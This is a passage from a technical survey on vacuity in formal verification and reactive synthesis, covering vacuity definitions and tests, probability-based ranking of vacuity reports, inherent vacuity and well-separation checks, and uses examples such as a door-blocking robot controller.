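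We only need to test the basic facts, such as grant, and not larger parts such as F grant. Suppose the requirement holds whatever we put in place of F grant. Replacing grant only turns F grant into something else, so the requirement also holds whatever we put in place of grant. In general, a formula that is vacuous in a larger part is also vacuous in the basic facts inside that part.

The same procedure exposes the blocking robot, whose specification is

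GF open → (GF robot in A ∧ GF robot in B).

"Robot in B" occurs positively in the formula. Replacing it with false makes the guarantee false and leaves ¬GF open, meaning the door stays closed from some step on. Every trace of the blocking robot satisfies this formula, so its pass is vacuous. The formula fails for the honest robot because the environment can open the door infinitely often. One extra model-checking run therefore distinguishes the two strategies.

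### Interesting witnesses and the cost of the check

An extra run is useful even if it finds no vacuity. When the model violates G ¬req, the model checker returns a counterexample trace that contains a request. Because the model satisfies the original requirement, a grant follows that request. Beer and colleagues called such a trace an interesting witness. An engineer can read it to check whether the system behaves as she intended.

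Different parts can need different witnesses. To show that req matters, we need a trace that violates GF grant. In such a trace the grants eventually stop, and since the requirement holds, the requests have stopped too.

At IBM, examining a witness exposed a problem in about 10% of the formulas that had passed non-vacuously. Since about 20% of the formulas that held at the first attempt were vacuous, this means that about eight more in every hundred had some other problem. Both percentages are equally old and come from the same group, but they suggest that a design can still be wrong after a non-vacuous pass.

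In 1999, Kupferman and Vardi extended the method from the restricted class of formulas that Beer and colleagues handled to CTL*, a much larger logic that contains LTL and can also express what happens on some or all continuations of a state. *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2004) describes Kupferman and Vardi's algorithm as three model-checking runs that sort the result into four kinds. For a positive ψ, the runs work as follows.

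| φ with ψ replaced by false | φ itself | φ with ψ replaced by true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | holds | vacuously true |
| fails | holds | holds | true, and ψ matters |
| fails | fails | holds | false, and ψ matters |
| fails | fails | fails | vacuously false |

The last row helps with debugging. If a requirement fails whatever ψ is, the cause may be a typing error elsewhere in the formula, and the engineer can skip studying a long counterexample.

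Once an engineer knows that φ holds, checking it for vacuity takes one more model-checking run for each occurrence of a basic fact in φ. Each run checks a formula no longer than φ, so its worst-case complexity is no higher, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of φ. Gurfinkel and Chechik argue that a vacuity check should accompany every model-checking run. The check is most valuable when the formula passes, because most tools then return no trace to inspect.

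### Rival definitions

The test with constants can go wrong when the same fact occurs with both polarities. For example, G(on → X on) requires that a lamp, once on, stays on. The first "on" is negative and the second is positive. Replacing both with true, or both with false, gives a formula that holds in every system. The test would therefore classify every pass as vacuous, even for a lamp that someone switches on at step ten and that then stays on, although the requirement constrains that lamp after step ten.

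Beer and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting their definition to a single occurrence of ψ. In 2003 Armoni and colleagues tried to extend it to all occurrences at once, and found that the results depended on things that ought to be irrelevant. Gurfinkel and Chechik illustrate the difficulty with very small models, and a lamp that is always on makes the same point. We can model this lamp with one state that leads back to itself. We can also model it with two identical states that alternate. Or we can add an unrelated light that blinks on and off. The lamp's own behavior is the same in all three models, but the results for G(on → X on) differ:

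| What may replace both occurrences of "on" | One state | Two identical states | With a blinking light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constants true and false | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |
| Any LTL formula about the model's facts | vacuous | vacuous | not vacuous |
| Any set of the model's states | vacuous | not vacuous | not vacuous |
| A new proposition, true or false at each step as we please | not vacuous | not vacuous | not vacuous |

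In the second row, adding the blinking light changes the answer because we can now replace "on" by "the light is on". The formula then requires that the light, once on, stays on, which is false. In the third row, drawing the lamp with two states is enough, because we can choose the set containing only one of them.

Whether a model satisfies a formula vacuously can also depend on the logic. Gurfinkel and Chechik take a model in which p is true only at the first step and q is true at every later step. It satisfies Xq → XXq, meaning that if q is true at the second step, it is also true at the third. Nothing in the model changes from the second step on, so any formula about the present and future has the same value at both steps. Replacing q with such a formula can't make Xq → XXq false, so the requirement is vacuous in q. If we add an operator for "at the previous step", we can replace q with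 "p was true at the previous step", which is true at the second step and false at the third. This makes Xq → XXq false, so the requirement is no longer vacuous in q.

Armoni and colleagues proposed the definition in the last row of the table. They replace ψ everywhere by a new proposition x, and call φ vacuous in ψ if φ holds however x behaves along each trace:

∀x φ[ψ ← x].

For LTL, one model-checking run is enough to cover the infinitely many patterns x can follow. We add to the model a variable x that may take either value at any step, and check φ[ψ ← x] on the enlarged model. Every pattern of x occurs on some trace of this model, so if the formula holds on all traces, it holds for all patterns. The enlarged model has twice as many states, but it is no harder to handle for tools that represent states by formulas, because they have no constraints on x to record.

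For branching-time logics, which can distinguish what happens on some continuations of a state from what happens on all of them, even this definition can give different verdicts on models with equivalent behavior. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore require the formula to hold in every model whose behavior is equivalent to M's, however x behaves there. For LTL, their definition coincides with that of Armoni and colleagues. It makes vacuity detection exponentially harder than model checking for the full branching-time logics, but the difficulty stays comparable for formulas that quantify only over all continuations.

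Another disagreement is whether to test a fact as a whole or one occurrence at a time. For the lamp that is always on, replacing only the first "on" in G(on → X on) with true gives GX on, which holds. The requirement is vacuous when tested one occurrence at a time, because the condition "if the lamp is on" never made any difference. It is not vacuous when the fact is tested as a whole under the definition of Armoni and colleagues.

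The reverse also happens with G(p → p), which is true whatever p is and is therefore vacuous in p as a whole. If p is sometimes true and sometimes false, replacing only the first p by true gives Gp, and replacing only the second by false gives G ¬p. Both fail, so testing single occurrences does not reveal that the formula has no content. The two tests therefore check different properties, and a thorough tool would run both when a fact occurs with mixed polarity.

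Researchers have continued to propose definitions of vacuity. Namjoshi suggested in 2004 that a part should count as idle only if no proof of the requirement uses it, whereas the definitions above count it as idle if the requirement can be proved in at least one way without it. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) covers properties that automata can express but LTL cannot, and reports that the check was efficient on real-world examples. *Timed Vacuity* extends the idea to real-time requirements, and examines in particular whether their time limits had any effect.

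The choice among these definitions matters less in practice than the number of papers suggests. Gurfinkel and Chechik proved that the definitions based on constants, formulas, sets of states and equivalent models agree whenever a subformula occurs with a single polarity. This condition holds for G(req → F grant), the door specification, and most requirements in which the trigger and the response are different events.

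### Several idle parts at once

A report that says only "vacuous" does not tell an engineer what to fix. Gurfinkel and Chechik wanted the check to return the largest parts that made no difference, alone or in combination. Suppose a requirement demands that whenever someone calls, a lamp or a buzzer is on:

G(call → (lamp ∨ buzzer)).

Suppose the requirement is that the lamp or the buzzer comes on at every call. If both come on at every call, we can replace either "lamp" or "buzzer" by false and the requirement still holds. It is therefore vacuous in each separately, but not in both together, because replacing both would leave G ¬call, which fails. If nobody ever calls, we can replace both at once, and Gurfinkel and Chechik say that the requirement is then mutually vacuous in the two propositions. A tool that tests one proposition at a time gives the same report in both situations, although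 the first system responds to every call and the second never receives one.

To compute such results, they use logics with more than two truth values. The simplest version has three: true, false and M, for "matters". We put M in the place of the part we want to test and evaluate the formula by these rules:

- true ∧ M = M, and false ∧ M = false.
- true ∨ M = true, and false ∨ M = M.
- ¬M = M.

We can test whether b matters in (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ c by replacing it with M. When a is true and c is false, the formula becomes (true ∧ ¬M) ∨ false, which simplifies to M, so b matters. If c were true instead, the formula would become M ∨ true, which is true, so b would be irrelevant. The method carries over to temporal formulas because, in a finite model, an operator such as "at some next state" is a disjunction over states.

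Mixed polarity is also a problem for the three-valued test. Testing b in b → b gives M → M, which evaluates to M, although the formula is true for every b. An answer of true or false always proves vacuity, but an answer of M rules it out only if b occurs with a single polarity.

For mutual vacuity, the logic needs many more truth values to record which combinations of facts made a difference. With n occurrences of basic facts, the calculation may amount to 3ⁿ model-checking runs, because each occurrence can stay as it is, become true, or become false. Ten occurrences give 59,049 combinations. Gurfinkel and Chechik conjectured that a tool working directly with many truth values could handle this in practice, since any one problem uses only a few of them, but they did not measure it in that paper.

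### Many vacuous passes are harmless

Finkbeiner's arbiter grants the bus to each client in turn, so it satisfies GF grant for each of them. The check therefore reports that G(req → F grant) passed vacuously in req, although nothing is wrong. Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel made the same observation about traffic lights in 2007. The requirement "whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green" is vacuous if the light turns green at regular intervals anyway, even though drivers would find that acceptable.

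One could reply that the requirement is too weak for such a traffic light, and that the engineer should demand GF green instead. Ben-David and Kupferman answer in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (2013) that engineers often apply one set of general requirements to many systems. A set for traffic lights has to suit both lights that respond to cars and lights that run on a timer.

Reports of harmless vacuity become a problem when there are many of them. Ben-David and Kupferman write that designers often ignore vacuity results altogether, and that some toolmakers now report only particular kinds of vacuity to avoid exhausting their users' patience.

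This seems to contradict IBM's claim that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem, especially since Shoham Ben-David is an author of both papers. Part of the explanation is that the researchers ran different checks. The original method left out some subformulas because Beer and colleagues thought vacuity in them would not be interesting. Kupferman and Vardi's definition covers every subformula, including triggers such as "a car approaches". The IBM claim therefore supports the narrower check but provides little evidence about the broader one.

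In *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007), Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah returned to a narrower check. They report a vacuous pass only if a requirement's condition never comes true, but the condition can be a pattern of events over several steps, such as a request followed two steps later by a cancellation. Under this definition, the timer-driven traffic light's pass is not reported as vacuous as long as some car approaches. The longer version of the work, by Ben-David and colleagues, also explains why the condition failed, using the automaton that the model checker has already built for the requirement. They write that in their experience this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem.

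Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel preferred to report only requirements that the environment enforces regardless of the system placed in it. Ben-David and Kupferman object that this criterion misses some real faults, and they would instead keep all the results and rank them.

### Ranking by probability

Their ranking depends on how likely the strengthened formula would be to hold by chance. In a random trace, a fair coin toss decides whether each basic fact holds at each step. The chance that no request arrives in the first n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so G ¬req has probability 0. GF grant has probability 1, because in an endless series of tosses, heads keeps coming up. Ben-David and Kupferman argue that the less probable the strengthened formula is, the more surprising it is that a system satisfies it, and the more urgently someone should look. Their ranking therefore puts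 a system without requests first and an arbiter with regular grants last.

They refine this in two ways. One is to measure the drop in probability from the original formula to the strengthened one. The other deals with formulas of the form Gθ, which make up most of the requirements engineers write. Such a formula always has probability 0 or 1, which leaves little room for ranking, so they remove the outer G and compare the probabilities of what is inside. For the two requirements G(a → F b) and G(a → X c) the numbers are:

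| Requirement | Strengthened formula | Its probability | Drop | Drop without the outer G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(a → F b) | GF b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G(a → F b) | G ¬a | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| G(a → X c) | GX c | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| G(a → X c) | G ¬a | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The drop is also smaller when a requirement offers many alternatives. If any one of three signals can satisfy c, removing one of them lowers the probability inside the G by only 1/16. This fits the intuition that an unused alternative is rarely a serious fault.

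In a random trace of the door specification, the door is open infinitely often and the robot is in each room infinitely often, so the original implication has probability 1. The strengthened formula that the blocking robot satisfies, "from some step on the door stays closed", has probability 0. The drop is 1, the largest possible, so the report about the blocking robot ranks at the top of the list.

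Computing these probabilities exactly is about as hard as LTL model checking. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore give an estimate that takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A basic fact gets 1/2, ¬φ gets 1 minus the estimate for φ, φ ∧ ψ gets the product of the two estimates, and Xφ gets the same estimate as φ. For φ U ψ, they use the fact that either ψ holds now, or ψ does not hold now, φ does, and φ U ψ holds from the next step. If f, s and e are the estimates for φ, ψ and φ U ψ, then

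e = s + (1 − s) · f · e, and so e = s / (1 − (1 − s) · f).

For p U q this gives 2/3, which is exact.

The estimate is calculated as if the parts of a formula were independent, so it is wrong when they are not. For example, it gives p ∧ ¬p a probability of 1/4, although the formula can never be true. Ben-David and Kupferman welcome most of these errors. The empty requirement G(p ∨ ¬p) has probability 1 but an estimate of 0, which puts it at the top of the list, where someone will notice that it is odd. Errors in the other direction can hide a real fault, but Ben-David and Kupferman consider them rare.

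The estimate exposed a flaw in one of the paper's own examples, idle U (¬idle ∨ err). Replacing err by false does not lower the exact probability, but it lowers the estimate from 6/7 to 2/3. The first "idle" is superfluous because the formula means the same as F(¬idle ∨ err) in every system, a defect called inherent vacuity.

Ben-David and Kupferman support the ranking with worked examples that match their intuition and experience, but they did not test whether engineers find more faults with it. The coin tosses are also a crude substitute for knowing what an engineer intended. Consider the requirement that a machine shuts down whenever it overheats. A well-cooled machine never overheats, so it satisfies G ¬overheat, which has probability 0 and goes to the top of the list even though it describes what the designers wanted. For such a precaution, a vacuous pass suggests that the cooling works,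 but it also means that the shutdown has not been tested. To check the shutdown, an engineer has to add overheating to the model and run the check again.

### Vacuity depends on the model

A vacuous pass depends on both the requirement and the model, so it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose we run the check on the door specification and find that in every trace the door stays shut from some step on. The robot may be blocking the door, but we would get the same report if the modeler had mistakenly left out the transition that opens it, or if the real door were broken and the model described it accurately. We would fix the first fault by changing the controller, the second by changing the model and the third by repairing the door. Beer and colleagues likewise listed the design, the specification and the environment as possible sources of the problem.

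If we know which part of the model is the system and which is the environment, we can narrow the search by testing whether the environment alone enforces the requirement. If a formula is inherently vacuous, the fault must be in its wording, because no change to the model would help. A related check, coverage, changes the model instead of the formula to find parts of the model that did not affect the result.

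The check is also weak, because a part of the requirement matters as soon as it makes a difference on one trace. A robot could first step back from S into room A, like the honest one, and behave honestly from then on if the door opens at the next step. If the door doesn't open then, the robot returns to S and stays there forever. This robot satisfies the specification, and its pass is not vacuous, because on some traces the door keeps opening and the robot keeps crossing. An interesting witness would show one of those traces, so an engineer reading it would see a robot doing its job and would not learn that if the door is one step late, it will never open again.

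## Checking for vacuity before there is a system, and while building one

The checks described so far need a model, because they test whether part of a requirement made a difference to that model. Synthesis starts without a model, and any fault in the specification carries over into the controller. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008), Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues observed that engineers tested specifications for synthesis only for realizability, and they worked out how to test a specification for vacuity without a system.

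### Vacuous in every system

Their main definition uses the test of Armoni and colleagues, which replaces a subformula ψ by a freely varying proposition x. A specification φ is inherently vacuous if it has some subformula ψ for which

φ ≡ ∀x φ[ψ ← x].

The formula on the right is normally stronger than φ. If the two are equivalent, ψ contributes nothing in any system. An example is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

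At every step the system is either busy or not, and a grant must follow in both cases, so the formula means GF grant. Replacing "busy" with x gives the same result.

Several people can produce this formula together, even though none of them would write it on purpose. One engineer requires a grant in normal mode, another requires a grant in power-saving mode, and a third writes that the device is always in one of the two modes. A slip by one person can have the same effect. For example, a beginner might write "once the error signal is on, it stays on forever" as G(error → (error U error)). Since p U p is true whenever p is true now, every system satisfies this formula, including one whose error signal turns on and off.

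Fisman and colleagues proved that if a specification is vacuous in every system that satisfies it, then the same subformula is idle in all of those systems. The definition therefore covers every such specification, even though it requires one subformula to be idle everywhere. Suppose φ has k subformulas and none of them is idle everywhere. Then for each subformula ψᵢ there is a system Kᵢ that satisfies φ and in which ψᵢ matters. We can combine K₁, …, Kₖ into one system that may start in any of them. Its traces are exactly the traces of its components, so it satisfies φ. It does so non-vacuously, because for each ψᵢ one trace from Kᵢ is enough to show that ψᵢ matters.

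The proof requires systems with more than one possible trace. If a system has only one trace and satisfies p ∨ q, then p or q is true at its first step and the other is idle, although neither is idle in general. Controllers meet this requirement because different inputs give them different traces. We can add about log₂ k input signals that φ doesn't mention and use them to select which of the k controllers runs.

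To test whether ψ is idle, we check whether some trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]. If none does, ψ is idle, because φ then implies ∀x φ[ψ ← x], and the converse always holds since x can take the same values as ψ. This takes polynomial memory (PSPACE), like any satisfiability test for LTL. For controllers, two formulas count as equivalent if the same controllers satisfy them. "A client eventually asks" is then equivalent to "false", because no controller can make a client ask. With this definition, the test takes doubly exponential time in the worst case (2EXPTIME), as realizability does, so at least in theory an engineer who can run a realizability check can also run this one.

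Without a system, it also makes sense to check whether weakening a formula changes its meaning. In Ben-David and Kupferman's example, idle U (¬idle ∨ err), the first "idle" is superfluous. We can find this by replacing it with true, which leaves the meaning unchanged, but not by replacing it with false, which changes the meaning. Weakening also finds whole requirements that the others already imply. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant in this way. Such formulas need not be mistakes, since an engineer may keep the requirements for two modes apart to refine them separately later. For synthesis, though, Fisman and colleagues would always use the simpler version, which gives a smaller system in less time.

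### Requirements that disable each other

Two sensible requirements can make each other pointless. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give this pair:

- If the button is pressed for more than 5 seconds, the assist function never stays off for more than 10 seconds.
- The button is never pressed for more than 3 seconds.

Some systems satisfy both, so a consistency check passes. But in all of those systems the button is never pressed for 5 seconds, and the assist function may stay off forever. One repair is to limit the 3-second rule to the time before startup.

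Post and colleagues call a requirement vacuous in a set if the rest of the set makes it equivalent to a simpler requirement. To find such cases, they rewrite each requirement as a forbidden sequence of phases. In the example, the forbidden sequence is that the button is pressed for more than 5 seconds while the assist function is off, and the function then stays off for more than 10 seconds. Their algorithm builds an automaton with clocks for each requirement to track how much of the forbidden sequence has happened, and runs all the automata in parallel. If no run can reach the last phase before a violation, the end of that requirement has no effect. Here the first automaton's clock has to reach 5 seconds, but the second automaton allows the button to stay pressed for at most 3.

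The algorithm was tested on ten software components from automotive projects at Bosch, with 258 requirements in all. Engineers had already reviewed all the requirements by hand. The algorithm proved eight components free of vacuity and ran out of memory on one. In the last, which had 81 requirements, it found an error that the review had missed. Requirement 71 said that if the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver brakes, regeneration must start in less than a millisecond. Requirement 3 said that the pedal's value lies "between 0 and 100", and the formal version excluded both endpoints. The pedal could therefore never be at 0, so requirement 71 never applied. Finding and correcting the error took about 30 minutes.

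The English text of requirement 3 was ambiguous rather than wrong, and the conflict appeared only when someone had to choose between < and ≤. More than sixty requirements separated the two that conflicted, so a reviewer was unlikely to notice the problem.

The figure of one vacuity report in ten components isn't comparable to IBM's 20% of formulas. IBM's figure came from first runs on particular models, while Post and colleagues made their count after a review and included only requirements that would be vacuous in every system satisfying the set.

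The number of requirements is also a poor predictor of how hard the check is. The component that exhausted the memory had only ten requirements, but their combined automaton had 2,520 locations and 340,326 transitions. The corrected set of 81 requirements gave 21 locations and 241 transitions, because many of its requirements ruled out combinations the algorithm would otherwise have had to explore. Post and colleagues expect the method to work for single components but probably not for a whole vehicle's requirements.

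### Vacuity in GR(1) specifications

*Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) reduces the vacuity check to LTL satisfiability for GR(1), the format that most practical synthesis tools accept. Maoz and Shalom look for vacuous elements of a specification, such as a rule or a goal, and for vacuous values in a variable's domain. A goal, for instance, is superfluous if no trace satisfies the rest of the specification while violating that goal.

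They also introduce vacuity cores, which narrow the search for the cause of a vacuity to the elements responsible. Suppose someone adds to the robot's guarantee the goal of being away from spot S infinitely often. The goal of visiting room A infinitely often already implies this, since the robot can't be in both places at once. If a tool reports only that the new goal is vacuous, the engineer has to search the whole specification for the reason. A core would identify the goal for room A.

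Maoz and Shalom found that vacuities are common in GR(1) benchmarks from the literature, that their tool detects them efficiently, and that removing vacuous elements can significantly shorten synthesis. One possible reason is that the standard algorithm's worst-case number of steps is proportional to the number of guarantee goals, so removing one superfluous goal out of three lowers that bound by a third.

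Redundancy is more troublesome when variables range over all integers, because the game then has infinitely many states. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) gives an example in which x starts at 0, each later step adds either 1 or a fixed positive number y, and x is required to eventually fall to −10,000. A person sees at once that this is impossible. The usual translation into a game doesn't detect the impossibility, because doing so requires combining arithmetic with reasoning about time, and the game solver then has difficulty detecting it too. A requirement that x never falls to −10,000 would be vacuous for the same reason.

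### Specifications that permit a vacuous controller

The door specification passes the test for inherent vacuity because the honest robot satisfies it non-vacuously. Fisman and colleagues also define a variant of the test that the specification fails. The variant checks only whether the strengthened formula is still realizable, not whether it is equivalent to the original. They prove that the strengthened formula is realizable for some subformula exactly when at least one controller satisfies the original vacuously.

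Replacing "robot in B" with false in the door specification again leaves the requirement that the door stay closed from some step on. The robot can enforce this by standing at S, so the strengthened specification is realizable. An engineer could learn this before synthesizing anything.

However, this variant also flags most ordinary requirements. It flags G(req → F grant), for example, because a controller can satisfy the stronger GF grant by granting all the time. The two results should be treated differently. In the door example, the agent could still win after we removed part of the guarantee, so it can force the assumption to fail. Removing "grant" from G(req → F grant) leaves G ¬req, which no controller can enforce because the clients decide when to make requests. So it helps to know which part of the formula made no difference, and whether the agent or the environment controls what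 remains.

### Asking for an interesting system

Another approach is to leave the specification alone and make the synthesis program avoid vacuous controllers, which such programs tend to produce. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues synthesized a two-client arbiter from the same requirements as Finkbeiner's in *Vacuity in synthesis* (2021), which extends their 2017 work. The smallest solution has two states and also ignores the requests. A controller that ignores its inputs needs little memory, so a search for small controllers finds it early.

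They therefore require every trace to satisfy φ and, for each basic fact in φ, at least one trace to be an interesting witness that the fact matters, such as a trace on which the grants to a client eventually stop. LTL can't express the second requirement, because a system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its traces do.

The method, bounded synthesis, fixes the controller's number of states in advance and uses a constraint solver to find the transitions and outputs. The solver must also number the combined states of the controller and an automaton. For the requirement on all traces, the automaton recognizes violations, which are runs that visit accepting states infinitely often. The numbers may never fall along a run and must rise after every accepting state. No loop through an accepting state can meet this condition, so a valid numbering proves there are no violations. For each witness,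 the automaton recognizes interesting traces instead, and the solver marks a path on which the numbers fall at every step until it reaches an accepting state. Since the numbers can't fall forever, the path keeps reaching accepting states.

One witness for each fact is a weak requirement, so Bloem, Chockler and colleagues also compare systems by which input sequences produce witnesses. System M₂ is at least as good as M₁ if, for every fact, each input sequence that produces a witness in M₁ also produces one in M₂. It is strictly less vacuous if, in addition, some input sequence produces a witness only in M₂. Their tool can start from one controller and search repeatedly for a less vacuous one. For the two-client arbiter, an intermediate controller still kept granting to one client when neither asked. The final controller, limited to four states, eventually stops granting to either client when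 there are no requests.

For any fixed number of states there are finitely many systems, so at least one is least vacuous, meaning that no other system of that size improves on it. Without a limit on size there may be none. For example, the specification (G r) → (F g) requires a grant at some point if the request stays on forever, and a witness is a trace with no grant. A controller can wait k steps and then give a grant only if the request has stayed on throughout. A controller that waits k + 1 steps produces a witness for every input that the first one does, and also for a request that first stops at step k + 1. Waiting longer is therefore always an improvement, but a controller that waits forever violates the specification.

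A specification can also have several least vacuous systems that are incomparable under the ordering. Suppose a specification requires at least one of two grants at the second step, and both if there is a request at the first. If there is no request, the controller can withhold either grant but not both. Each choice produces a witness that the other lacks.

### Whether less vacuous means closer to intent

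Bloem, Chockler and colleagues conjecture that a system that satisfies its specification non-vacuously is likely to be closer to what the user wanted. They had no industrial users to ask, so they ran a related test: they deleted some requirements from three complete specifications of two-client arbiters and ran their tool on what was left. In all three cases the tool produced an arbiter that also satisfied the deleted requirements, after three, four and one rounds of synthesis.

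However, the deleted requirements all limited grants that nobody had asked for, and a search for traces without grants naturally favors controllers that give few of them. The experiment shows that the tool can recover requirements of this kind, but it provides little evidence about whether the tool can recover a missing deadline or fairness rule. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues caution that success isn't guaranteed in general.

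Their own example with (G r) → (F g) counts against the conjecture, because the less vacuous controllers keep a persistent client waiting longer, which few designers would want.

The ordering doesn't work for the door specification, which is a harder case. Let the input be the environment's attempts to open the door, which fail while the robot stands at S in front of the closed door. A witness that "robot in B" matters is a trace on which the door is open infinitely often, and a witness that "open" matters is a trace on which the robot does not keep visiting both rooms. The table compares the blocking robot, the honest robot, and a robot that steps back once but returns to S for good if the door doesn't open immediately.

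| Robot | "Robot in B" matters | "Open" matters |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Never | Always |
| Honest | If the attempts continue forever | If the attempts stop |
| Steps back once | If the door opens immediately and the attempts continue forever | In all other cases |

A trace that witnessed both facts would violate the specification, because the door would keep opening but the robot would not keep visiting both rooms. So a correct robot can gain witnesses in one column only by losing them in the other. Each of the three robots already has a witness of one kind or the other for every input, so all three are least vacuous and none is better than the others. Each time the blocking robot defeats the assumption, this counts under the ordering as evidence that the assumption mattered.

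The basic requirement of one witness per fact excludes the blocking robot. But like the ordinary vacuity check, it accepts the robot that steps back once, and a search for a less vacuous controller cannot improve on that robot.

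## The non-interference view: the agent must not cause its own assumptions to fail

The robot that steps back once and then blocks the door for good passes a vacuity check, but its effect on the door is still wrong. On the non-interference view, an agent may rely on its assumptions but must not make them fail. Bloem and colleagues compare an agent that does so to a coach who injures his own player. The coach has kept his contract on the standard view, but he has broken it on the non-interference view.

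In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe a flight stabilizer whose environment is the pilot. The stabilizer adds small forces to those the pilot applies, and it must keep jitter in the total force low. It can do this only if the pilot's commands are well behaved, so the specification assumes that they are. But the pilot reacts to the stabilizer's forces, so the stabilizer could satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into erratic steering, which violates the assumption.

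Defenders of the standard view would rewrite the assumption. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, consider that repair for a door much like ours. They agree that it would work, but object that an engineer would have to find every situation the robot could exploit, and that these can be numerous and hard to spot. Their own example includes one that an engineer who had thought of doors might still miss. A robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle. When the two are adjacent, neither may move towards the other, and the specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if they stay adjacent for long. When the obstacle is in the lower left corner, the synthesized robot heads for its goal only if the goal is already close. Otherwise it may drive to the corner and trap the obstacle there,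 which violates the assumption, so the robot no longer has to patrol.

### Well-separation and how to check it

A specification is well-separated if the agent can never force the environment to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, studied the property for GR(1) and built tools that detect its absence. As Conner and colleagues describe the check, it needs only an ordinary GR(1) solver:

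1. Keep the environment's initial condition, rules and goals as they are.
2. Delete the agent's initial condition and rules, so that it may choose any output at any step.
3. Replace the agent's goals with the single goal "false".
4. Solve the resulting game.

The agent cannot achieve "false", so it wins this game only if the assumption fails. If it can win from at least one state the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated.

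We can check the door specification with the formula for winning states given earlier. The option "the goal is true now" never applies, so a state can enter the set in only two ways. Either the door is closed and the robot can keep it closed, or the robot can force a move into a state already in the set. The state with the door closed and the robot at S enters the set, because the door cannot open at the next step and the robot can stay at S. The other five states never enter, because the environment can open a closed door when the robot is elsewhere and can leave an open door open. The game starts in the only state in the set, so the robot can defeat the assumption from the beginning.

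The repaired assumption, that infinitely often the door is open or the robot is at S, passes the check. The assumption's goal is true whenever the robot is at S, and when the robot is anywhere else, the environment can make it true by opening the door.

The implementation by Conner and colleagues distinguishes violations that the environment cannot avoid by any legal initial choice from those that the agent can force only from some later state. The door specification has the first kind, but it would have the second if the door started open. The environment could then keep the door open forever, and the robot could force a violation only after the environment had closed it at a bad moment. The implementation also reports whether the forced violation concerns an initial condition, a rule or a goal. If a further rule required a closed door to open at the next step, a robot at S would leave the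 environment with no legal move, and the violation would concern a rule.

To help engineers find the cause, Maoz and Ringert compute a core, a minimal set of assumptions that makes the specification non-well-separated. In the door example, the core consists of the rule that a closed door stays closed while the robot is at S and the goal that the door is open infinitely often. Either one alone is harmless. *Spectra*'s tools highlight the core in the text of the specification and can also compute a strategy an agent would use to force the violation.

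Fisman and colleagues' realizability test for vacuous controllers also flags harmless requirements. The well-separation check, by contrast, removes only the agent's requirements, so a positive result always concerns an assumption that some agent could cause to fail. It can still give false alarms, because it ignores those requirements. If we forbade the robot to spend two consecutive steps at S, it could no longer block the door, but the check would give the same result.

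Maoz and Ringert evaluated their tools on 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation is a common problem. If a specification is non-well-separated, a controller could exploit it, but whether a synthesis program will return such a controller depends on the program and on the strategies available to it.

### Restricting the assumptions

An engineer can avoid the problem by using only assumptions that no agent can defeat. In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (2010), D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues proposed such restrictions to avoid what they call anomalous controllers. In their example, a factory's robot arm carries two types of product from an in tray through an oven, a drill and a press to an out tray. The arm must not postpone either type indefinitely. No controller can guarantee this unless raw products keep arriving, so the specification assumes that each type appears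 on the in tray infinitely often.

The arm can make this assumption fail. In the model, a product can reappear on the in tray only after the arm has put it on the out tray. If the arm left every product of one type on the in tray, that type would never arrive again, and the arm would no longer have to produce either type.

D'Ippolito and colleagues recommend that assumptions be compatible, meaning that the environment can achieve them under any controller. To check this, we exchange the players' roles and test whether the environment can win a game whose goal is the assumption. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, part of the documentation for the synthesis tool MTSA, gives a command for this test. The guideline also excludes assumptions about the agent's own behavior, such as one mentioned by Chatterjee and colleagues, that the system eventually turns its output signal on. The system can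 falsify this assumption by leaving the signal off.

If the assumptions are compatible, no controller prevents the environment from meeting them, so any synthesis program can be used. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, and our example supports their view, because the original door specification fails it even though the honest robot satisfies that specification without interfering.

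In later work that Bloem and colleagues summarize, D'Ippolito and co-authors therefore put requirements on the controller as well. An assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. A best-effort controller may prevent this after some history, but only if every other controller that achieves the guarantee would also prevent it after the same history. The blocking robot is not a best-effort controller, because the honest robot starts in the same state and leaves the door free to open. The robot that steps back once isn't one either, because after returning to S it could step back again.

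### Levels of cooperation

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer compare controllers by what they enforce and what they leave possible. A controller enforces a property if all its runs have it. A controller leaves a property possible if, at every point of every run, the environment could still act so that the whole run has the property.

They start from seven conditions. The controller may enforce the assumption, the guarantee, or the implication from the assumption to the guarantee. It may also keep any of these three possible, or keep it possible for the assumption and the guarantee to hold together. Seven conditions give 128 combinations, but many are equivalent. For example, a controller that enforces the implication and keeps the assumption possible also keeps both possible together, because every run on which the assumption holds also satisfies the guarantee. Only 15 levels remain, including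 the one that requires nothing.

Six of these levels make the controller correct in the ordinary sense. Bloem and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical IT provider's contract. If the customer's computer breaks, the provider must eventually deliver a new one, or the customer must end up with a working computer and free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade is eventually cleared, and that the computer will eventually work if the road is clear and a technician keeps working on it. The provider can also block the road on purpose.

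| Level | What the provider does |
|---|---|
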